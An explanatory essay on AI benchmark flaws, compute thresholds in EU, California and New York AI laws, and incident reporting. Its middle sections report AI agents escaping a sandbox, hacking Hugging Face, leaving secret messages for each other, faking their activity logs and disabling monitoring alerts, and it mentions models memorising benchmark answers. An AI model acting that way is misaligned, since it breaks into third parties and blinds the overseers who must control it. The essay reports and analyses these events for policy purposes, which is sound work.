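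*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examsines how common such problems are, starting with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. About 59% of all the papers therefore either defined a contested idea or gave no definition. Only 53% presented a case for the benchmark's validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

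Using a contested definition is not necessarily a mistake, since readers can allow for the choice if the paper states it. It is harder to excuse the 22% of papers that gave no definition and the 47% that made no case for their validity. These percentages are somewhat rough because reviewers who judged the same papers agreed only moderately.

People can also misinterpret the results of a good test. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they are less comfortable with treating the same score as a measure of logical reasoning.

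### More steps, more error

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can go wrong in more places. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) groups these places into three layers: the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. In one case it cites, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. In another, agents' success rates in simulated shop conversations varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer.

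Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, of which 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Without this correction, agreement can look high by chance alone. For example, two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Caban chose the papers to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so the share across the whole field may differ.

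More broadly, Caban claims that errors at the three layers multiply. If the layers preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid information, the final score preserves only 42%. This warning is useful, but Caban could not estimate the loss at the grading layer for any of the benchmarks examined, so the combined loss has not yet been measured.

For the most alarming abilities, realistic tests may be impossible to run safely. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies that tested models released up to mid-2025 for traits such as deception and self-replication. None earned a high rating for external validity, which is how far a result carries over from the test to real use. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers might never be able to get evidence that would earn a high rating for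 the most dangerous traits. A regulator can therefore conclude little from a weak rating about whether the ability exists.

### One model, two scores

Test conditions can change a score even when the tasks stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. To play, a model needs a harness, the software around it that provides tools, memory and instructions.

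ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must decide what to note down for later moves. The second, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
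| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures in the news, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each column and come from different effort settings. The gap between the columns is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

OpenAI had objected to the benchmark's official harness before it released Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

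The argument for using 62.7% as the headline score is that every company's model is tested under the same conditions, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this argument as a criticism of OpenAI's score. Its title overstates the adapter's role, because the adapter lets Astra keep its earlier thoughts but does not work out the games for it.

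The case for 99.9% is that OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them this way in its own products, so this setup is closer to what customers get. The human volunteers also kept their memories between moves. 99.9% is the better figure for judging how well the whole system learns an unfamiliar game, while 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies through a common interface.

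A harness can help a model so much that its score is no longer comparable to people's. In a third setup, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and other tools. The volunteers had no such tools, so ARC Prize says these results measure the model and its tools together.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both main scores with labels. Anyone who uses a score in a contract or a bet also needs to specify the harness, because Astra meets a threshold of "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" with one harness and misses it with the other. Epoch AI faced a similar problem in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and scores rose significantly. It retested key models and removed the older results from its default chart.

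### How a test wears out

Even under fixed conditions, a score can lose its meaning over time, most simply through saturation, as with Astra's adapter score on ARC-AGI-3. Earlier, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, both too close to zero to distinguish the models usefully. The benchmark was most informative in the few months between those results and Astra's.

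OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by filtering an older benchmark, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress.

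OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests were too strict. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. In one case, the description covered one bug and the tests covered three.

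About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are flawed. A model that solved all the rest and none of these would score about 84%, so the leading models may have been much closer to the practical maximum than a score of 80.9% suggests.

Some models had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes.

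The two faults make each other worse. A model that has seen the original fix can supply a name that nobody could infer from the description, but other models will probably fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect a better memory of the answers.

METR's maintainers, by contrast, found that the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one of 27 issues. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a model kept failing, where overly strict tests are most likely. METR mainly found the opposite error, in which bad fixes pass. A benchmark can have both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

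METR notes that Anthropic's models had led the test for most of its history, which may have given OpenAI a commercial motive to drop it. But OpenAI published examples that others can check, including the leaks in its own model.

The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete work pass. The Decoder reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

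Both benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote to check a particular change. Such tests can work well for that purpose but be unreliable for assessing other solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing models, which costs more but makes leaks less likely.

### When a flawed test is still useful

Most of these critics still want people to use benchmarks. METR describes them as one piece of evidence about AI progress, and Caban rejects the view that agent evaluations are worthless. Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed".

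The argument for keeping an imperfect test is strongest when its error is known and stable. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, its owner can subtract two to get their true weight, and can see whether they are losing weight without correcting the reading. Similarly, based on METR's results, halving the SWE-bench Verified score gives a rough estimate of the share of fixes maintainers would accept, for models like those METR studied.

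That correction may not work for newer models. Leaks can help one model more than another, depending on their training data. METR also found weak evidence that the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was growing by about 10 points a year, but the trend was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the leading models.

Wallach and colleagues answer the "kind of work" defence by arguing that such evaluations are no longer sufficient now that people use AI in so many real settings. Branford and Kraft (2026) add in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmarks remain in use partly because nobody has a better alternative. The lack of an alternative is a fair reason to keep using them for rough comparisons, but it does not make any individual score more accurate.

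How much error is tolerable also depends on whether a test overstates or understates what a model can do. A company that wants to automate bug fixes loses money if the test overstates it. For a developer checking whether a model has a dangerous ability, an understatement is worse. Overly strict tests and a harness that discards useful reasoning both lower scores. A standard harness may therefore be fair for ranking companies' models but a poor choice for deciding whether one is safe to release.

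## Numerical triggers and listed events in AI statutes

The main AI statutes in Europe and the United States mostly use measures other than benchmark scores. A law that tied duties to a benchmark score would inherit that benchmark's problems, including its dependence on the choice of harness. The statutes instead identify an advanced model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, a big developer by its annual revenue, and a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the dollar value of the damage. They also list the events that a developer must report to the government. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company, and a California official concluded that the state's list did not cover the incident.

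### The lines in three laws

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations across all of a model's training, not the number per second, though the two are easily confused. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators about to vote on a training-compute threshold, at one point defines FLOP as operations "per second".

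Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. People could dispute whether a given model meets this test, so Article 51 presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

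The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or it learns that the model will. In the notice, the provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the factors the Commission may consider, including the number of parameters, the cost of training, benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that the threshold does not cover.

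In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to apply these rules. They are not binding, but they fill in much of what the Act leaves open:

- A model normally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.
- A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.
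- Providers may estimate their compute from the hardware they used or from the model's design, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

The margin of error matters when an estimate is close to the threshold. A provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is just over the threshold of 10²⁵.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer of such a model must publish some basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state.

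A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It has additional duties to publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford this work but is a poor indicator of danger. A new laboratory with rich investors and no sales could train one of the most capable models and avoid the heavier duties for a year or more. It would still have to report incidents, but the section on civil penalties, which sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, names only large frontier developers.

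| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of crossing it | A presumption that the provider can contest | The model is a frontier model, with no route to an exemption |
| A model below the line | The Commission can designate it | Outside the definition |
| Revenue test | None for this classification | More than $500 million for the heavier duties |
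| Who can change the number | The Commission, subject to objection by the Parliament and the member states | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

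MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original version of the act combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with computing costs of more than $100 million. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) adds that a $500 million revenue requirement replaced the cost test. The change spares developers a separate calculation for each state, but any flaw in California's definition now also applies in New York.

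### Working out the number

For the transformer, the design behind most language models, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, it is trained on. Processing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Then calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more.

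Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the EU's threshold and 38% of California's. The model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU's law but is not a frontier model under California's. Training a model of that size, Meta crossed the EU's threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens and would have needed about 41 trillion to cross California's.

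California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The gap is smaller than it sounds because compute is the product of model size and the amount of training text, which developers usually increase together. A company with a model exactly at the EU's threshold would reach California's by making its next model 3.2 times as big and training it on 3.2 times as much text.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only those active parameters, because both laws count operations that computers actually perform. If a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time, and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. An outsider who knows only the model's advertised size would include all the parameters and get 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above both thresholds and twenty times too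 high.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the model to make the good ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes computation, even when the model learns nothing from most of them, but the formula leaves this computation out unless someone adds it separately.

SB 53 expressly includes operations used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications in a model's computing total. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train on text and another 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds California's threshold, although neither stage would exceed it alone.

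Two companies can also contribute to the same total. If a start-up uses a tiny amount of computation to adapt an openly available frontier model, the original training still counts toward the adapted model's total, so the adapted model may well be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. The start-up has not, so it is not a frontier developer. The one-third rule in the EU's guidelines has a similar effect, except that a company making very large modifications takes on duties of its own.

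### Why legislators count computation

SB 53 includes criteria for a good trigger. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will take before it begins, because it has to reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months. Benchmark scores are available only once there is a model to test, and a count of deaths comes later still. This lets the California definition cover a company that has begun training and "intends to use" enough computation.

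A training compute threshold is also simple, because people can agree on the result of a multiplication even if they disagree about what intelligence is. A developer might dispute for years whether its model is "advanced", but it would struggle to dispute its own records of how long its chips ran.

Training compute is harder to verify without the developer's records. Anyone can calculate it for Llama 3.1 because Meta published the number of parameters and training tokens. If a company publishes neither, outsiders have to estimate compute from its chips, electricity use and spending, and these estimates can easily be off by more than the gap between the model's compute and the threshold.

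Legislators also had a substantive reason to count operations. The committee's September 2025 analysis attributes most progress in AI to scaling, or putting more resources into training. On that view, the models trained with the most computation are generally the most capable, so legislators can identify them by counting operations, without defining capability.

### How compute drifts away from capability

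The connection between training computation and ability is closest among models of the same age and type. It weakens as training methods improve, because developers can then reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed halved every year (a hypothetical rate), an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in 2029. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that a model capable of catastrophic harm might eventually need less computation to train.

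Distillation is a more direct way to get ability with little compute. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model picks up part of the large one's skill. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model is arguably a new model with a short training run of its own. The EU's Act is a little broader because its preamble includes the generation of artificial training data in the total, which would cover producing the large model's answers.

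Using more computation after training can also improve a model's results. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort, although its training compute was the same. A law that counts only training compute would classify the model the same way whether or not longer reasoning improved its results.

All of these changes let capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Growing computing budgets have the opposite effect, pushing more models above it. The committee's analysis cites a projection that some models would use about a hundred times as much training computation by 2026 as in 2023. A threshold that covers only a few leading models when legislators write it can therefore cover many ordinary ones a few years later. Raising it would exempt the ordinary models, but also more of the small, efficient ones that might be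 dangerous.

Governor Gavin Newsom raised this problem in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that covered models that took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. He objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

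The bills' different consequences help explain the apparent inconsistency. SB 1047 would have required independent audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, crossing the threshold mostly obliges a company to look for risks and publish what it does about them. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the company does some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem, and the legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need another law.

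Bommasani and colleagues argued that no single threshold would be adequate, and that policymakers should be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value. The EU gave its regulator much of that freedom. An earlier draft of California's act let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, but California dropped that power during the summer of 2025. Under the final act, the Department of Technology makes recommendations, with the first due by 1 January 2027, and they take effect only if the legislature passes them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the choice of which companies the law should cover is among those that will shape its effect for years.

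A yearly review can correct a numerical threshold that has become outdated, but it is less useful when an event occurs that the drafters did not list.

### When harm becomes a number

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it.

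Some exclusions narrow this further. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and risks from information that is already public in much the same form are also excluded.

The law uses this definition as part of its definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis (July 2025) describes a draft in which several kinds of incident counted even if nobody got hurt. The September analysis lists the later cuts among changes that the bill's supporters made "to address opposition concerns".

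| Type of incident | Draft of July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or removing them | The same, but only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The same, with a revised definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | Loss of control that causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury |
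| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | The same, but only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

One change went in the opposite direction. The July draft set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 victims, and the enacted law lowered it to more than 50. This made little practical difference to reporting, because an event with more than 50 victims would be hard to conceal anyway.

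### The Hugging Face break-in, clause by clause

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company had been measuring how good the models were at hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop such attacks to get an accurate measurement. OpenAI had not told the models to attack another company. Mission Local describes an investigation by METR that found about 700 agents took part.

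The case depended on the statute's list of incidents. Compute and revenue were not at issue, because OpenAI is the kind of company those thresholds were meant to cover. Whether the hack met the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework was also irrelevant under the statute. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

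The clause on weights covers access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. It does not apply here because the agents broke into another company's servers, and no deaths or injuries have been reported.

The catastrophe clause partly fits the incident, since the conduct it lists includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the harm was far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The clause could be read to cover any harm, however small, from the kind of conduct that might have been catastrophic. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, which excludes near misses.

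The hack can fairly be described as a loss of control, and it falls outside the clause only because the clause requires death or bodily injury. Under the July 2025 wording, OpenAI might have had to report the hack if Hugging Face's losses counted as damage to money or property. Under the enacted wording, loss of control of a model could cause $900 million in damage without meeting this clause or the one on catastrophe, as long as nobody was killed or injured.

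The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm, and it is the hardest to rule out. Two of its conditions are that the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer and that it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems to meet both.

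The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to defeat its controls, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. A test of whether a model can find flaws in software is not obviously a test of whether it will falsify its logs. OpenAI could reply that it had invited the models to defeat security measures, so the test would elicit some defeat of OpenAI's own measures. That argument is weaker for what the models did after they left the test environment.

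The last condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but the act doesn't give a baseline for the increase or a way to measure it. One could argue that the incident met this condition because hundreds of agents carrying out an unauthorised attack and covering their tracks plainly raises the chance of a billion-dollar incident. The argument against is that they attacked a single company, caused limited damage, and showed an ability that OpenAI already knew about because it was testing for it. On the text alone, Snow's conclusion is sound for weights, catastrophe and loss of control, and debatable for deception.

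This condition is a standard in a list of rules. Awkwardly, the first decision falls to the company, which discovers the incident and has to work out whether to report it. The state asks developers to explain on its form why an event qualifies. A developer that decides an event doesn't qualify has no form to fill in, so the state may never learn that there was a decision to make. Members of the public can also send reports, but only if they know about the event.

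The act defines "critical safety incident" twice. The clause on model weights covers damage to property in the chapter that protects whistleblowers, but not in the part that requires companies to report incidents. An employee's job may therefore involve dealing with a theft of weights that leads only to property damage and counts as a critical safety incident under the first definition but not the second.

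A duty to report would not have made the hack public either. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that does not identify companies. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure gave the public far more information about the hack than the statute would have.

A spokesperson for the office defended the result to Mission Local by saying that the law does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable up to a point, since an agency that receives thousands of reports about password leaks may overlook a serious incident. But the Hugging Face case was more serious than a password leak, even though it fell short of a billion dollars in damage. The same is true of incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which models gained unauthorised access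 to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but the text of the vetoed bill partly supports him. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, even if no one was injured, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. California might therefore have had the same argument over what counts as an increase.

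### Redrafting after the event

On 21 August, a month after its disclosure, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

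The proposal would close a gap in SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the computation already used to train it. A model halfway through a very large training run may therefore not count yet, even if it can hack well. The new wording would also make conduct the test instead of injury, and the word "could" would include near misses. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify.

The definition closely fits the incident that preceded it, as rules written just after an incident tend to, but it might not cover other events. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that autonomous agents connected to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May. Taking over a public website does not necessarily expose anything confidential. An agent that deleted a hospital's records without reading them would fall outside the definition even more clearly. The definition also covers only third parties,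 although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, the advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, welcomed the request. He thought it useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before it is released. Others thought the request suited OpenAI. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that the company could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Both views can be right, and neither affects whether the wording would work.

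The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. In September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the governor had ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. Extending the law to model development was still a proposal in December, when *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) described the Assure Act, a new bill that would also cover more companies and bring in outside auditors.

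A better list of incidents would still leave the developer to notice an event, investigate it and decide whether it meets the definition. Auditors would address this reliance on the developer. Outside investigators studied the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI chose to let them in, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

### Suing without the list

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably interferes with public rights, such as safety. The second claim is that the company made deceptive promises about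 safety. Neither claim depends on whether the hack was a critical safety incident.

The remedies also differ. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have paid at most $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. If the problem is common to the industry, OpenAI's conduct could look less unreasonable, or the attorney general could sue other companies as well.

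Some of the evidence in the suit is also relevant to the deception clause. Bonta cites an early October report by OpenAI that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Ordinary internal use is not an evaluation, so the parties would argue about whether the agents had used deception and whether the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased, rather than about what a test was designed to elicit.

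A nuisance claim can cover events that nobody thought to list, because a judge looks at the conduct as a whole after the fact. But this gives developers little warning. A company can calculate before a training run whether it will use more than 10²⁶ operations, but not whether a court will later find its testing unreasonable. In early December 2026, three weeks after Bonta filed the suit, OpenAI still did not know how a court would judge its testing.

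## Graded scales: how autonomy is measured and regulated

California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without "meaningful human oversight", but the act does not specify how much oversight is meaningful. An engineer might approve every command an AI agent runs, read its log once a day, or learn what it did only when a victim reports it. Autonomy is roughly the absence of such oversight, so it also comes in degrees.

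Autonomy also has several dimensions: how long a system works without supervision, how many kinds of action it can take, how freely it chooses its intermediate goals, and how easily a person can step in. A thermostat runs unattended for years but can only switch the heating on and off. An AI agent with access to a company's email and bank account might do far more damage in five minutes.

A system can gain on one dimension while losing on another. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. The older model was more autonomous if the measure is time without supervision, but most employers would rather trust Astra with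 a long job.

Four widely used texts and measures each grade something different:

| Text or measure | What it grades | Where the verdict changes | Who applies it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, definition of an AI system | Independence from human involvement | Just above fully manual operation | The system's provider |
| US Directive 3000.09 on weapons | Who selects and engages targets | When the weapon can do both without further input | The Defense Department |
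| SAE levels of driving automation | Who watches the road, and who takes over when something goes wrong | At each of six levels | The carmaker |
| METR's time horizon | The length of task a model can complete alone | Nowhere; the result is a number of hours | METR |

### The EU's minimum

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". In non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interpreted this phrase as requiring only some independence from human involvement, which excludes systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that waits for a clerk to type in the data and then works out a recommendation by itself meets this requirement.

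The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, but on a broad reading of that term, even a pocket calculator might be autonomous. The definition excludes calculators because it also requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. The word "autonomy" therefore barely distinguishes AI from other software. This is tolerable because the definition only determines whether the Act can apply, and the Act imposes few or no duties for most AI systems that meet it.

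The degree of autonomy matters more for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Once Article 14 applies, the people overseeing these systems must be able to override their output and stop them. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. That rule is far easier to check than a "level of autonomy", although two people could satisfy it by confirming every match without careful review.

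### "Appropriate" human judgment over weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition covers only this function, so a drone that flies itself for ten hours but fires only at a target its operator chose is semi-autonomous. A ship's gun that picks out incoming missiles and shoots them down is autonomous, even if a sailor is watching and can switch it off.

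The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The department's summary of the policy also calls for "appropriate care" by operators and "appropriate performance" by the weapon under realistic conditions.

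Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify what the 2012 text had left ambiguous. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, described the update as "a clarification, not a major change". The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase had been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been very significant.

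The US government defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper for those talks, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that judgment is different from manual control. A system that intercepts missiles has seconds to react, so a sailor who had to approve each shot might act too late. In that case the human judgment comes earlier, when a commander decides to switch the system on in a particular place.

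This is a good argument against one fixed level for all weapons, but it gives no reason why the department could not set levels for particular kinds of weapon. Without such levels, an outsider can rarely show that a design fails the test. The directive partly compensates by requiring senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 revision clarified which weapons need this review.

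The directive also excludes, among other things, mines, unarmed vehicles and "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It would therefore not apply if the military ran agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, however little supervision they had.

### When a carmaker declares its own level

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the best-known graded scale of autonomy. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both, but the driver must keep watching the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver can look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car can bring itself to safety if something goes wrong, so nobody has to be ready to take over, but it too works only in certain places or conditions. A Level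 5 car does not have that restriction.

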